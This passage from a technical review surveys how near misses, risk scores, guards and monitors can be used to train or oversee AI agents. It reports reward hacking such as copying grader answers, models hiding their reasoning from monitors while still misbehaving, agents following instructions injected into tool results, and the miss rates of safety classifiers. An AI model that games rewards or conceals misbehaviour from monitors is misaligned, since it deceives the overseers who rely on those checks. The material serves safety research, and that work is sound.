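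In the deployment example, nobody would have to decide that holding a production key is worth 0.5. If runs that read the key often ended in unauthorised logins, the learned score would rise at that step. It could also rise at steps nobody had thought to list. Intrinsic fear was a forerunner of this idea, but Lipton and colleagues still chose by hand how many steps before a catastrophe counted as dangerous.

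### From hidden states to a risk score

Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *TRACES*, built a risk score of this kind for agents that use tools. A second language model, the observer, reads the run without taking part in it. As it reads, it represents the text internally as long lists of numbers, known as hidden states, which encode much of the text's meaning. The researchers tried two open models as observers, Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.1-8B, and left both unchanged. The score takes four steps to compute:

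1. Each time the agent acts, take the observer's hidden state from one of its later layers.
2. Compress the hidden state and measure how well it matches each of eight learned patterns, or "mechanisms".
3. Combine the hidden state with the eight matches, and add the change in all of these since the previous action.
4. Pass the result to a small recurrent network, which keeps a running summary of the run and updates it at every action.

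After action t, the network outputs q_t, the estimated probability that the whole run will turn out unsafe, given everything up to that point.

The patterns come from a separate training stage that uses no safety labels. Li and colleagues examined the steps that matched each pattern most strongly. One pattern picked out cases where a tool had returned an irrelevant web page and the agent carried on anyway, and 96.7% of its strongest matches came from unsafe runs. A designer could easily leave this precursor off a list. However, the runs are synthetic, so the pattern may partly reflect how the benchmark simulates web pages.

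Because the labels apply only to whole runs, the researchers needed a rule for the steps in between. In a safe run, training pushes the score towards 0 at every step. In an unsafe run, it pushes the score towards 1 with a weight that grows as the run goes on:

w_t = ((t/T − ρ) ÷ (1 − ρ))^γ, or 0 if t/T is below ρ

T is the number of actions in the run, ρ is the opening fraction of the run in which scores are not pushed upward, and γ sets how steeply the weight grows. With ρ = 0.4 and γ = 1, the first four actions of a ten-action run have no weight, the seventh has a weight of 0.5 and the tenth has a weight of 1. Another term penalises the model if a later score in an unsafe run does not exceed an earlier one by a set margin.

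This schedule spares the developer from labelling every step, but it also causes some of the rise in the score. Training pushes the score in an unsafe run to start low and end high, even if the danger was present from the first step, for instance because the user's request was malicious. The timing of a sharp rise is therefore weaker evidence of when the danger began than it appears.

### Early separation and early alarms

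The main test used ATBench, a set of 1,000 runs averaging nine turns. About half the runs are unsafe, and the researchers kept a fifth of the full set for testing. They scored each test run after 20%, 40%, 60% and 80% of its actions and calculated the AUROC at each point. AUROC is the percentage chance that a randomly chosen unsafe run scores higher than a randomly chosen safe one, so 50 is no better than random guessing. They averaged the four figures to measure how well the scores separate unsafe runs from safe ones early on. They also reported an early detection rate, the share of unsafe runs that triggered an alarm before the final action.

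| Method | Accuracy on complete runs | Recall on complete runs | Early detection rate | Early separation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| TRACES with Qwen3-4B | 83.0 | 93.9 | 47.5 | 82.2 |
| TRACES with Llama-3.1-8B | 85.5 | 91.9 | 41.4 | 77.9 |
| AgentDoG with Llama-3.1-8B | 82.5 | 73.7 | 54.5 | 62.9 |
| Qwen3-4B prompted as a judge | 49.5 | 100.0 | 53.7 | 50.0 |

TRACES scored 82.2 on early separation, compared with 62.9 for the best competing method, AgentDoG, a language model fine-tuned to classify runs as safe or unsafe. But AgentDoG did better on early detection. TRACES is much better at ranking partial runs by danger than at raising the alarm in time. With its chosen alarm threshold, it gave no warning before the final action in more than half of the unsafe runs.

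The last row of the table shows why recall, the share of unsafe runs that a method flags, means little by itself. Qwen3-4B labelled every complete run unsafe, which gave it perfect recall, and its early detection rate also beat that of TRACES. But its accuracy equals the share of test runs that were unsafe, and it separated safe from unsafe runs early on no better than chance. One variant of TRACES also flagged too many runs, to a lesser degree. Applying the whole-run label to every step raised early detection with Llama-3.1-8B from 41.4% to 86.9%, but lowered the share of early alarms that were correct from 75.9% to 56.6%.

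False alarms would be a much bigger problem outside the benchmark. The figures for TRACES with Qwen3-4B imply that it flagged 28 of 101 safe test runs. When half of all runs are unsafe, most alarms are still correct. But if the deployment agent commits one violation in 500 runs and the error rates stay the same, only about one alarm in 150 would be correct. A higher threshold would remove many false alarms and some correct ones.

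The score is also less accurate on unfamiliar data. On ASSE-Security, another set of agent runs, the Qwen3-4B version had an early separation of 96.9 when trained on that benchmark and 69.7 when trained on ATBench.

*Goal-Drift Probes* also found strong signals of failure in an agent's hidden states. It used those of a Qwen2.5-7B model working on ALFWorld's household tasks to predict failed runs three steps ahead, with an AUROC of 0.989. But a score that high can have a trivial cause. In *The Probe Detected the Banner, Not the Attack*, a similar detector scored 0.998 on web pages where an attacker had planted visible instructions. The labels recorded only whether planted text was present, so the result could not establish that the model had recognised the instructions as malicious. A risk score for the deployment agent might likewise rely on the word "production" and still do well on a test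 set where that word is common in unsafe runs.

### Telling a near miss from a false alarm

In one ATBench run, the agent collects information about sales leads, stores personal contact details in a customer database, reads account data, and creates a $129.99 checkout that nobody has confirmed. The TRACES score rises sharply at the sixth of ten actions, when the agent stores the contact details, while AgentDoG's score rises at the ninth. If the agent had asked for confirmation before the checkout, the run would have been the sort of near miss a developer wants to find.

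In another run, the agent checks an invoice, confirms that the payee is active and verified, and then sends a payment reminder. The agent does everything properly, but the score jumps when the agent looks up the payee. Li and colleagues class this as a false alarm, but the definition at the start of this section would count it as a near miss, because the score rose sharply and no harm followed. The score cannot distinguish a false alarm from a real near miss. A developer could restart the agent many times from the moment of the jump and count how often the run ends in harm, but that takes a lot of compute and requires an environment in which the agent can act.

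If the labels record only actual harm, the risk score fails to flag near misses, just as an outcome cost does. A run in which the agent tries an expired production key counts as safe, so training pushes the score towards 0 even at the attempt. A model trained only on runs with dummy keys learns that trying keys is safe.

Labels based on what the agent did, rather than on what happened next, would avoid this problem. But somebody would then have to decide that trying the key was unsafe, and learning a risk score from outcomes was meant to leave such judgements to data.

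### Using the score to train an agent

Li and colleagues also tested whether the score could make an agent safer. Their benchmarks contain only records of finished runs, which an agent cannot act in, so the researchers cut existing runs at up to 200 intermediate points, 60% of them in unsafe runs. At each point, Qwen3-4B, now acting as the agent, proposed several possible next actions, and TRACES scored the run with each one added. The researchers then used direct preference optimisation, which trains a model on pairs of outputs, to make the lowest-risk action more likely and the highest-risk action less likely.

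All the proposals at a given point share the same history, so their ranking depends only on how much each one raises or lowers the risk. The ranking therefore doesn't penalize an agent for already being in a dangerous situation. A simple penalty on high scores would penalize every later action in a risky run, including the ones that made it safer.

GPT-5.2 judged the resulting agents on points they had not trained on. It rated 22% of the original agent's actions unsafe, compared with 18% after training on TRACES scores and 20% after training on AgentDoG scores. If the test points came from the same pool of 200, the fall of four percentage points with TRACES amounts to fewer than eight actions. No tool calls ran, so the study does not establish whether complete runs became safer or whether the agent could still finish its tasks. The researchers describe the evidence as preliminary. Gaming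 would be most likely to appear when an agent can try new behaviour against the score, but this agent trained only on a fixed set of pairs.

A learned score could also replace hand-picked values, such as 0.5 for holding the key, as the potential in reward shaping. Because the score comes from earlier runs, it would still vary from step to step when no run in the current group contains a violation.

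### A forecast with a recovery action

A high risk score tells a guard when to step in, but not what to do next. Pandya, Bland and colleagues (2025), in *From Refusal to Recovery*, train one model to do both, using ideas from control theory. They start from a failure margin ℓ, a measured distance from failure. For a shopping agent with a $50 budget, the margin is 50 minus the total in the cart. The safety value of a situation is

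V = max over policies of (min over future steps of ℓ)

The safety value V is how close the agent will come to failure if it does everything it can to avoid failure from now on. If V is negative, failure is already unavoidable. A car that is 10 metres from a wall and needs 15 metres to stop has a positive margin but a negative safety value, so a guard that monitored only the distance would react too late.

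The model learns a similar value for each proposed action, which is the smaller of the margin just after the action and the safety value of the resulting situation. If this value is positive, the guard allows the action. Otherwise, it substitutes the action the model rates as safest.

TRACES estimates what is likely to happen, while the safety value measures what the agent can still prevent. When the deployment agent reads the production key, the TRACES score may rise, but the safety value would stay positive because the agent can still decline to log in. Defining near misses by safety value would therefore exclude most encounters with keys. That definition would suit actions that use up the agent's remaining options, such as deleting the only backup before a risky database change.

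In a text-based driving simulation, a guard built on a one-billion-parameter model reached the goal safely in 77.3% of runs and failed in 18.8%. The best general-purpose model in the comparison, GPT-5 with minimal reasoning, succeeded in 39.5% and failed in 59.4%. The shopping test is much weaker evidence. The trained model kept seven of eight carts within budget, up from five before training, but GPT-4o also kept seven within budget without any training for the task.

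Pandya and colleagues compared their guard with one trained to predict whether the next action would cause a crash. That guard stopped the car whenever it predicted a crash. It had the lowest failure rate, but only because stopping ended the simulation before the crash, and no more runs reached the goal than without a guard. Giving it a recovery policy hardly helped, because its warnings came too late for recovery. A coding agent can usually stop safely and ask the user, so late warnings are less of a problem for the production key than when the agent is halfway through changing a live database and stopping would leave the data inconsistent.

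The guard overestimated its ability to recover. It flagged only 56% of the proposed actions from which its recovery policy would have failed. The method also needs a simulator that reports real outcomes, and the safety rule has to stay the same after training.

### Comparing whole runs

Developers can also train agents on judged runs without estimating risk at each step. *Learning When to Act or Refuse* introduces MOSAIC, in which the agent plans, optionally writes out a safety check, and then calls either an ordinary tool or a refusal tool that ends the run. The agent attempts each task four times. A judge model compares every pair of attempts and awards one point for a win and half a point for a tie, so each attempt scores between 0 and 3.

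Pairwise comparison lets an early refusal score higher than a late one. Suppose a user asks an agent for customers' card numbers. In one attempt the agent refuses at once, in two it reads the records before refusing, and in a fourth it exports them. The table shows the GRPO advantages under pairwise comparison and under a simpler judge that passes any run ending in a refusal. It leaves out MOSAIC's smaller terms for format and length.

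| Attempt | Pairwise score | Advantage | Advantage with pass or fail |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Refuses at once | 3 | +1.41 | +0.58 |
| Reads the records, then refuses | 1.5 | 0 | +0.58 |
| Reads the records, then refuses | 1.5 | 0 | +0.58 |
| Exports the records | 0 | −1.41 | −1.73 |

The simpler judge reinforces reading the records as strongly as refusing at once. If all four attempts ended in a refusal, the simpler judge would give the agent nothing to learn from, while pairwise comparison would still favour the earliest refusal. It would do so because the researchers wrote in the judge's instructions that the agent should refuse harmful tasks "straight away".

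On AgentHarm, a benchmark of malicious requests, training halved the harm score of Qwen2.5-7B from 0.18 to 0.09 and raised its refusal rate on harmful tasks from 74% to 87%. Six more training runs with the same settings gave harm scores from 0.03 to 0.15, with a mean of 0.10 and a 95% confidence interval of ±0.06. Across these runs, the models refused 75% to 94% of harmful tasks and 8% to 31% of harmless ones. So the method probably reduces harm on average, but a single training run could improve refusals a lot or hardly at all.

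The same training reduced Phi-4's refusal rate on harmless tasks from 43% to 19%, but raised its harm score from 0.06 to 0.09. The model also followed 39% of the malicious instructions hidden in tool results, up from 28%.

Replacing pairwise comparison with a judge that rated each run on its own gave a harm score of 0.14 and a refusal rate of 79%. Both figures lie within the range of the six repeated runs with pairwise comparison, so the differences could be due to chance. The evidence for pairwise comparison is firmer on hidden instructions, where the agent followed 44% with separate ratings and an average of 33% across the repeated runs. The reward favors early refusals, but the benchmarks did not measure how early the agent refused.

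The judge was also unreliable in small ways. In one training run, it picked the attempt shown first in about 60% of comparisons. In a published example, it ranked a refusal to answer a harmless question about sound therapy second of four attempts, ahead of two that answered the question.

### Where the labels come from

Learning a risk score requires examples of unsafe runs, which are rare. That rarity is also why near misses are attractive as a training signal. The ATBench training set contains about 300 unsafe runs. An agent that commits one violation in 500 runs would need about 150,000 runs to produce as many.

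One response is to label single steps, so that each run supplies several examples. *ToolSafe* provides a set of proposed tool calls, each labelled safe, controversial or unsafe before it runs. The "controversial" label could roughly mark near misses. A guard trained on these labels was right about 85% to 95% of the time on three test sets. When agents received its feedback, their harmful tool calls fell by 65% on average, and they completed about 10% more legitimate tasks while under attack from hidden instructions. *AgentForesight* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues) also works step by step, using an auditor that sees only the run so far.

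Another response is to generate the rare cases. *StepGuard* (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2026) generates an unsafe run around one chosen risky step. It then keeps everything before that step and generates two new endings, one in which the agent refuses and one in which it finds a safe way to continue. In the deployment example, all three versions would read the production key, and only one would log in. A guard trained on them cannot rely on the presence of the key, because the key appears in both safe and unsafe versions. A fourth, harmless run uses the same tools, so the guard does not learn to treat a tool as dangerous in itself.

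In tests on two benchmarks, the StepGuard model cut the success rate of attacks by 77.3% on average, while the share of legitimate tasks completed fell by 2.8 percentage points. These are good results for a guard that judges the next action, but a risk score trained on StepGuard's data with whole-run labels would be misleading. Each group in the data has one unsafe and two safe versions of the same opening, so the score that best fits the opening is about one in three, regardless of how often harm actually occurs. A developer could use manufactured runs to train the model to recognize danger, but would need ordinary runs to train it on how common danger is.

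### When accurate forecasts do not help

Even an accurate risk score may do little to prevent failures. In *The Intervention Paradox*, Vasudev, Russak and colleagues (2026) trained a small model to predict whether an agent would fail its task, using 7,636 steps, each labelled with the final outcome of its run. The model reached an AUROC of 0.94 on unseen tasks. It then intervened whenever it predicted failure with a probability above 0.6, up to three times per run, either by undoing the last action and letting the agent try again or by letting the action stand and adding a warning.

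They tested three agents on HotPotQA (100 questions that require combining several sources), GAIA (30 general assistant tasks) and ALFWorld (202 household tasks). The table gives the change in success rate, in percentage points, for the best of four versions of the intervention:

| Agent | HotPotQA | GAIA | ALFWorld |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen-3-8B | −2.3 | −4.4 | +2.8 |
| GLM-4.7 | 0.0 | −4.4 | +1.1 |
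| MiniMax-M2.1 | −25.5 | −30.0 | +0.5 |

Interventions can rescue a run that would have failed, but they can also spoil one that would have succeeded. Let p be the failure rate without intervention, r the share of failing runs that intervention rescues, and d the share of successful runs that it spoils. Then

change in success rate = p × r − (1 − p) × d

which is positive only if p > d ÷ (r + d). In a pilot with 50 ALFWorld tasks, intervention rescued 12% of the failing runs and spoiled 56% of the successful ones. It would therefore help only if the agent failed more than about 82% of the time. The agent failed 89% of the time, so intervention produced a small gain.

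Better prediction would not have changed much. On HotPotQA, the researchers calculated that intervening only in runs that were going to fail would have raised success by 4 to 8 percentage points. Qwen-3-8B succeeded 57% of the time with no intervention, 51% when the trained model chose when to intervene, and 49% when interventions came at random steps at the same rate. All the damage on HotPotQA came from interventions at the first two steps, when the agent often already had the right answer. This is a problem for any method valued mainly for its early warnings.

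These experiments measured task success, but a safety violation usually matters far more than a failed task. If a violation is H times as bad as a failed task, and intervention does no harm beyond making the runs it spoils fail, then intervention has a net benefit when p × r × H > (1 − p) × d. Suppose the deployment agent commits a violation in one run in 500, and intervention prevents half of the violations but spoils 5% of the other runs. Intervention is then worthwhile if a violation is at least 50 times as bad as a failed deployment. That ratio seems easy to accept for a login that exposes customer data, but not for a skipped check that is usually harmless.

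The objection is weaker when the score serves only as a training signal, because nothing interrupts the agent mid-run. A related problem remains, which is that a model can predict failure accurately from things the agent cannot change, such as the difficulty of the task. GRPO removes part of this problem by comparing attempts at the same task, which cancels out any difficulty that raises every attempt's score equally. It does not correct for chance events during a run, so if a tool happens to return an error in one attempt, the agent is penalized for the rise in risk.

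### When every step passes its check

*Compositional Policy Violations* (Kurady, Grandhi et al., 2026) describes runs that break a policy even though each step complies with the rule that applies to it. In one example, a purchasing agent may spend up to $100 on an item without approval and up to $250 a day in total. It makes three purchases of $90, each within the limit for one item, but together they cost $270. In another, an insurer requires a manager to review any application with more than $250,000 in past losses. The first document lists $210,000, so the application passes. A later document adds $75,000, but nobody repeats the check.

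A monitor that reads only one step cannot detect either violation, however accurate it is, because the step does not contain the necessary information. Such monitors therefore cannot be a complete source of labels. Risk scores are still an option because TRACES keeps a summary of the whole run, and the ToolSafe and StepGuard models also read the earlier steps. In principle, any of them could detect that the agent had already spent $180.

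Li and colleagues report a failure of this kind. A user told an agent to ignore credit limits, and the agent ran a series of paid searches, generated 10,000 artificial personal profiles and started an expensive rendering job. The TRACES score stayed low throughout because each call looked valid and the harm lay in the total cost.

An ordinary counter handles such cases better. If the agent has spent $180 of its $250 daily limit, the counter can show that another $90 purchase would exceed the limit and log a near miss if the agent stops before making it. Someone has to specify the quantity and the limit by hand, but the written policy usually states both already.

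The counter must also use the original records. In a third example from Kurady and colleagues, an insurance application has four possible exceptions to the guidelines, and any application with three or more must go to a senior reviewer. Later steps resolve one exception by correcting an address, remove one as a duplicate and dismiss one as too small to matter. The final check counts only the remaining exception and lets the application through. A coding agent that summarises its own progress could likewise drop the line about the production key, and a counter or risk score based only on the summary would miss the problem.

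## The case for monitoring near misses without training on them

Penalties, potentials and risk scores all feed near misses back into training. A developer can instead keep near misses out of the reward and use them only to monitor the agent, investigate what went wrong and fix it. The argument for this approach is that a near-miss count is informative as long as training has never pushed the agent to lower it. Similarly, nobody paid the drivers in the near-crash study to lower their counts.

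If the deployment agent has never lost reward for trying production keys, a fall in its logged attempts on similar tasks probably means that it is trying them less often. Once attempts reduce its reward, a fall in the count no longer supports that conclusion.

### Selecting with a test and training on it

*Validating against a misalignment detector is very different to training against one* (MacDermott, 2025) illustrates the difference with a calculation. Suppose a developer has a long list of training ideas, and only 10% of them produce an aligned model, one that pursues what its developers intend. A test passes 90% of the aligned models and fails 90% of the misaligned ones. The test is also easy to circumvent, because a small change would make a failing misaligned model pass without making it aligned.

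The developer could train a model, test it at the end, discard it if it fails and start again with another idea. If the developer tried 100 ideas, nine of the ten aligned models would pass, and so would nine of the 90 misaligned ones. A model that passes therefore has a 50% chance of being aligned. Since 18% of models pass, the developer would need five or six attempts on average to get one that passes.

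If training instead penalises the model for failing the test, MacDermott expects the probability to stay at about 10%, because the smallest change that avoids the penalty leaves the misalignment in place. Unlike the 50%, which follows mathematically from the assumptions, the 10% is a judgement about how training is likely to change a model.

An analogy in the same post makes the judgement plausible. Alice wants to give a million pounds to a French speaker, so she asks strangers to translate a phrase and pays the first person who can. Bob puts the phrase and the prize on a poster, and the first passer-by looks up the translation. Both use the same test, but Bob learns almost nothing from it about who speaks French.

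Selection works less well when aligned models are very rare or the test is weak. If 1% of ideas work and aligned models are only twice as likely to pass as misaligned ones, a model that passes has about a 2% chance of being aligned. The calculation also assumes that the ideas succeed or fail independently. If they mostly fail together, trying another one helps little.

### OpenAI's experiment with a monitor in the reward

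The main experimental evidence for this position comes from OpenAI. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*, Baker and colleagues (2025) trained a model on coding tasks while a second model monitored its reasoning for signs of reward hacking, such as making tests pass without writing the code they were meant to check. The monitor's verdict counted towards the reward. *A Concrete Roadmap towards Safety Cases based on Chain-of-Thought Monitoring* (2025) summarises the result. Training against the monitor can improve task performance and suppress some unwanted behaviour, but it can also lead a model to stop reasoning openly about misbehaviour while it continues to misbehave.

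OpenAI acted on this finding when it released two open-weight models later that year. According to the *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), OpenAI put no direct training pressure on either model's reasoning, so that other developers could monitor it. As a result, the reasoning can contain false or unsuitable statements, and OpenAI advises developers not to show it to users unfiltered.

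The experiment is most relevant to hesitation, the one near-miss signal that exists only in the agent's reasoning, and is weaker evidence about blocked calls. Its monitor could read the model's reasoning but not its tool calls or code edits. Baker and colleagues chose this setup to study pressure on the reasoning alone. *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* reports Josh Levy's objection that the setup made concealment the easiest option, and that a monitor that could also see the actions might have made honest work easier than hiding. Later experiments with stronger or more varied monitors have sometimes produced honest models, so the 2025 result shows that concealment is a serious risk but not an inevitable one.

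### Near-miss monitoring in use

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, counts its blocked calls and acts on the count. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a setting in which a guard, instead of the user, approves the agent's actions. The agent can read files, and edit those inside the project, without a check. A classifier built on a language model checks most other calls, such as shell commands and web requests. It receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations, which could otherwise lead it to a bad decision.

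When the classifier blocks a call, the agent receives the reason and an instruction to find a safer way without working around the block. After three blocks in a row or 20 in one session, the agent stops and a person takes over. If the agent runs without a user interface, the program ends the run instead. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) gives the same two limits for the version that became the default on several plans in August 2026.

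The classifier works in two stages. A fast filter blocks whenever it is in doubt, and a slower stage then reasons about the calls the filter flagged. Anthropic published these error rates for the original version:

| | Harmless calls blocked (10,000 real calls) | Dangerous calls missed (52 real cases) | Data leaks missed (1,000 synthetic cases) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fast filter alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
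| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

In the 52 real cases, the agent had gone beyond what the user wanted. The classifier missed 17% of them, or about nine cases, so the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to the action.

A developer who treats blocks as near misses has to decide which stage to log, because the fast filter alone raises about 21 times as many false alarms as the full system. Vorwerck (2026), in *Running auto mode in production*, reports that about 10% of sessions at Gusto, a software company, had included a block since mid-May, and treats this as evidence that the classifier is useful. But if Anthropic's 0.4% false-alarm rate for the full system applied at Gusto and the errors were independent, false alarms alone would produce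 a block in about 10% of sessions if each session had 26 harmless calls. Someone therefore has to read the blocked calls to find out how many were near misses.

The limits on repeated blocks are much less sensitive to such errors. At a false-positive rate of 0.4%, an agent would make about 5,000 harmless calls before it collected 20 false blocks, and three in a row would almost never happen by chance. But false blocks cluster when an agent keeps retrying the same harmless call. A session that reaches the limit should therefore be reviewed, but reaching it is not proof that the agent was going to cause harm.

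Returning control to a person helps only if the person pays attention. In Anthropic's study of 1,053 paid testers, one permission prompt in each session showed a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused it 13.6% of the time, while auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers' refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. If the agent interrupts a person only after three blocks, that person sees far fewer prompts and may examine them more carefully, but the study did not test this.

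OpenAI monitors the coding agents that its own staff use, and in March 2026 it reported covering 99.9% of internal coding traffic. According to *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct* (Tarre, 2026), the monitor reads each session after it ends and passes suspicious cases to people. Over five months and tens of millions of runs, it raised about 1,000 alerts of moderate severity, many of them from OpenAI's own deliberate tests, and none at the highest level. The lack of top-level alerts is only modestly reassuring without a figure for how often the monitor misses risky conduct.

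Those figures do illustrate an advantage of monitoring. They imply at most about one moderate alert per 10,000 runs. Under GRPO, at most about one in 1,250 groups of eight runs would contain a run with such an alert, so a penalty would teach the agent very little. People can read 1,000 alerts in five months, and a single alert may expose a fault worth fixing.

### Repairs that leave the reward alone

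Investigation can also establish why a near miss happened. Anthropic lists four reasons an agent might attempt a dangerous action: it oversteps while trying to help, it misjudges what the action will affect, it follows instructions that an attacker planted in a file or web page, or it pursues a goal of its own. A penalty for using the production key is the same in all four cases. If the deployment agent mistook the key for a test key, clearer labels may solve the problem. If it logged in because of instructions planted in a web page, the developer needs to screen web pages.

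Sometimes the classifier that monitors an agent needs fixing, rather than the agent itself. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, inserted synthetic attacks into records of real coding runs and gave Anthropic the ones that auto mode's classifier had missed. Anthropic responded mainly by giving the classifier more information, such as whether a code repository was public. Apollo then tested it again, adding a second set of attacks. The classifier caught about half of the attacks it had previously missed and missed about 2% of those it had previously caught. Over both sets, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. Anthropic never saw the second set, so the improvement there is good evidence that the changes also help with attacks Apollo had not shared.

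#### Hardening the environment

A developer can also remove the opportunity for harm. In *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, Thaman (2026) gave 13 models multi-step tasks in data processing, log analysis and similar work that allowed shortcuts, such as skipping a required step or copying answers from a file meant for the grader. Hardening the environment reduced the share of cases in which agents exploited a shortcut from 6.5% to 0.8%, a relative reduction of 87.7%. Task success barely changed, at 83.2% before and 82.8% after.

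The hardened version checked each step explicitly, randomly varied intermediate results, protected the files used for grading and gave agents access to fewer files. Protecting the grading and its files had the largest individual effect, a relative reduction of 41.5%, followed by restricting file access at 36.9%. One agent had copied its answer from the grader's folder but solved the task honestly once the folder was removed.

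The equivalent for the deployment agent would be to keep production keys off the build machine. This would prevent the login, but the agent might still use a key it found elsewhere. All 13 models exploited shortcuts more often on harder versions of the tasks, including two that had never done so on the standard versions, so a clean record on easy tasks is weak evidence of how a model will behave on difficult ones. Thaman also expects hardening to have diminishing returns as models find subtler exploits. Hardening the environment lowers the near-miss count even if the agent's habits stay the same, so a developer should not treat a difference between the counts before and after as a change in the agent.

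#### Rules derived from failures

In *FIRE*, Agarwal and Jain (2026) turn precursors, the states that come before failures, into rules for a running agent without retraining it. They ran an agent twice on each of a large set of command-line tasks and looked for a recognisable precursor to each failure. Each rule specifies the kind of task it applies to, the state that triggers it, and either an instruction to give the agent or an action to block. For example, some agents opened the only copy of a damaged database and altered the evidence they were supposed to recover. The rule blocks the agent from opening the database until it has made a complete copy.

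Agarwal and Jain then froze the rules and tested them on 14 relevant tasks, with two attempts at each. The agent succeeded in 17 of 28 attempts with the rules (61%) and in 11 without them (39%). A sham condition interrupted the agent at the same moments with generic advice to review its work, and it succeeded in 10 attempts (36%). The content of the rules therefore seems to matter more than the interruption. The evidence is not conclusive, since the 25-point difference between the rules and the sham has a 95% confidence interval of 7 to 46 points, and the planned significance test gave p = 0.061.

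These results look much better than those of Vasudev and colleagues, whose interventions often spoiled runs that would have succeeded. One likely reason is that FIRE's rules are narrow. They never triggered on 16 other tasks in the test, and the researchers had already dropped several broader rules that did nothing or made results worse. But the researchers designed the rules to help agents finish tasks reliably, not to prevent violations, and they drew the test tasks from the same pool they had used to develop the rules. Both researchers co-founded the company that makes the software that runs the rules.

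#### Warnings as text

Writing rules by hand takes expertise, so another option is to let the agent write them. *Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals* (Gallego, 2026) tests this in five small grid worlds, each with a hidden safety objective. In each round, the model attempts a task three times and gets a warning for each dangerous step, but no explanation. It then rewrites a short list of rules for itself before the next round, without any change to its weights. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, the median number of warnings in the final round was zero in all five worlds.

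Gallego also added false warnings. When half of all harmless steps triggered one, the safety score fell by only 15% on average, probably because the model could compare several attempts and disregard warnings that did not recur. The score did not fall in two worlds, but it fell by 59% in one where the agent should follow a rule even when no supervisor is present. In another world, false warnings on 5% of harmless steps made the agent unsafe, although higher rates did not.

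A developer could feed a guard's blocks back to an agent in this way, and the occasional false block would probably do little damage. Gallego did not test missed dangers but expects them to be more harmful, because the agent gets no hint that anything was wrong. Auto mode errs mostly by missing dangers.

### Selection without a penalty

Critics can object that keeping the count out of the reward does not stop people from optimising it. If a developer keeps repairing an agent until the count falls, or releases whichever version has the lowest count, versions whose near misses go unlogged have an advantage. MacDermott accepts that developers can overfit to a test by using earlier results to choose what to try next, but considers the problem much smaller than when the test is part of training.

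*When should we train against a scheming monitor* calculates the risk by sorting the models that training might produce into aligned models (A), misaligned models that the monitor detects (W), and misaligned models that it misses (S). Suppose their probabilities are 30%, 60% and 10%. If the developer discards every model that the monitor detects and starts again, only A and S remain, in a three-to-one ratio. This raises the chance of ending up with an aligned model from 30% to 75%, but it also raises the chance of an undetected misaligned one from 10% to 25%.

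This is an improvement if the developer would otherwise have released the models with detectable misalignment, because it cuts the total chance of misalignment from 70% to 25%. But if the developer would have stopped the project on detecting misalignment, it raises the chance of releasing a model with misalignment that nobody can detect.

The same framework gives a condition for training directly on the monitor's signal. Let R be the factor by which training raises the ratio of aligned models to undetected misaligned ones. The chance of an undetected misaligned model does not increase as long as

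R ≥ 1 + P(W) ÷ P(A)

In the example, R has to be at least 1 + 0.6 ÷ 0.3 = 3. If training only removes the detectable models, R is 1 and the condition fails. The more often the monitor finds misalignment across possible models, the more the training has to favour aligned ones. Nobody has a reliable way to measure R for a real agent, so the formula mostly clarifies what a developer assumes by training on the signal.

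Choosing between model versions by their near-miss counts also selects for low counts, but far more weakly than training does. Choosing the best of eight versions extracts at most three bits of information from the count. If training penalizes near misses, a single step with 32 prompts and eight runs per prompt uses the counts from 256 runs. People who compare versions also have time to read the logs and replace a measure that no longer seems trustworthy.

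This reply is less convincing for text feedback. Gallego describes the goal as the highest reward with no warnings, which is still optimisation against the warning signal, though through written rules rather than weight updates. The safeguard is that a person can read the rules. A rule to ask before using any production key would be reassuring, whereas a rule about which actions trigger warnings would show that the agent was learning about the monitor.

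A near-miss count can also enter the reward by accident. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), a position paper by researchers from several laboratories, warns that training can put pressure on a model's reasoning even if the reward does not depend on it directly. Blocks could have a similar effect. Suppose a developer trains the deployment agent behind a guard that ends a run after three blocks in a row, and the ended run gets no reward because the service is still down. GRPO then makes the blocked behaviour less likely, although nobody added a penalty. To keep the count out of the reward, the developer could train in a sandbox where the guard records its decisions without enforcing them, but then an agent that tries a dummy key loses no reward and may even complete the task because of it.

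### The cost of giving up a dense signal

Refusing to train on near misses also wastes information, because they are probably much more common than violations. A developer who does not train on them may release an agent with a fault that training could have removed. *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* quotes interpretability researcher Neel Nanda, who argues that all training uses some stand-in for the behaviour developers want, so the question is which stand-ins to use.

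In a reply quoted in the same post, Bronson Schoen says the important thing is to keep some detector out of training. A developer who trains on actions can still check the reasoning, and one who also trains on the reasoning has to examine the network's internals. If the developer trains on every available signal, nobody can tell whether the agent has improved or has only learned to satisfy the detectors.

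Developers could therefore train on some near-miss signals and only monitor others. *When is it better to train on the alignment proxy*, a response to MacDermott, argues that some proxies are more useful in training and others are more useful held out of it. For the deployment agent, a developer might penalise blocked logins, which break a written rule, and use the IBM metric, which detects skipped checks, only as an independent test.

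The test may not stay independent, though. *Held out monitors sometimes degrade even when not trained* reports that training against one monitor can make a second monitor less accurate, even if the second was not used in training. The experiments used one small model in one coding environment, so they do not establish how common this is. The post recommends having specific evidence that a reserved monitor will keep working. Checking the monitor's accuracy several times during training would reveal a decline sooner, but a developer who keeps adjusting the training in response will gradually optimise against that monitor too.

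Developers can also train on near misses without penalising them. *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* suggests having a judge model describe the misbehaviour, turning the description into a general principle, and training the agent to follow that principle. This is meant to teach the agent to avoid the whole class of behaviour, including forms the detector would miss.

A simpler option on the same post's list is to discard the run. In the earlier group of eight, the run that tried an expired production key got the same advantage as the three other successful runs. If the developer removes it, those three get about +1.15 each instead of +1, and the removed run is neither rewarded nor penalised. Training would then stop rewarding logged near misses, but a run whose attempt wasn't logged would stay in the group and earn the same +1.15, so discarding runs still favours unlogged near misses.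 The post leaves open whether this works better than a penalty.

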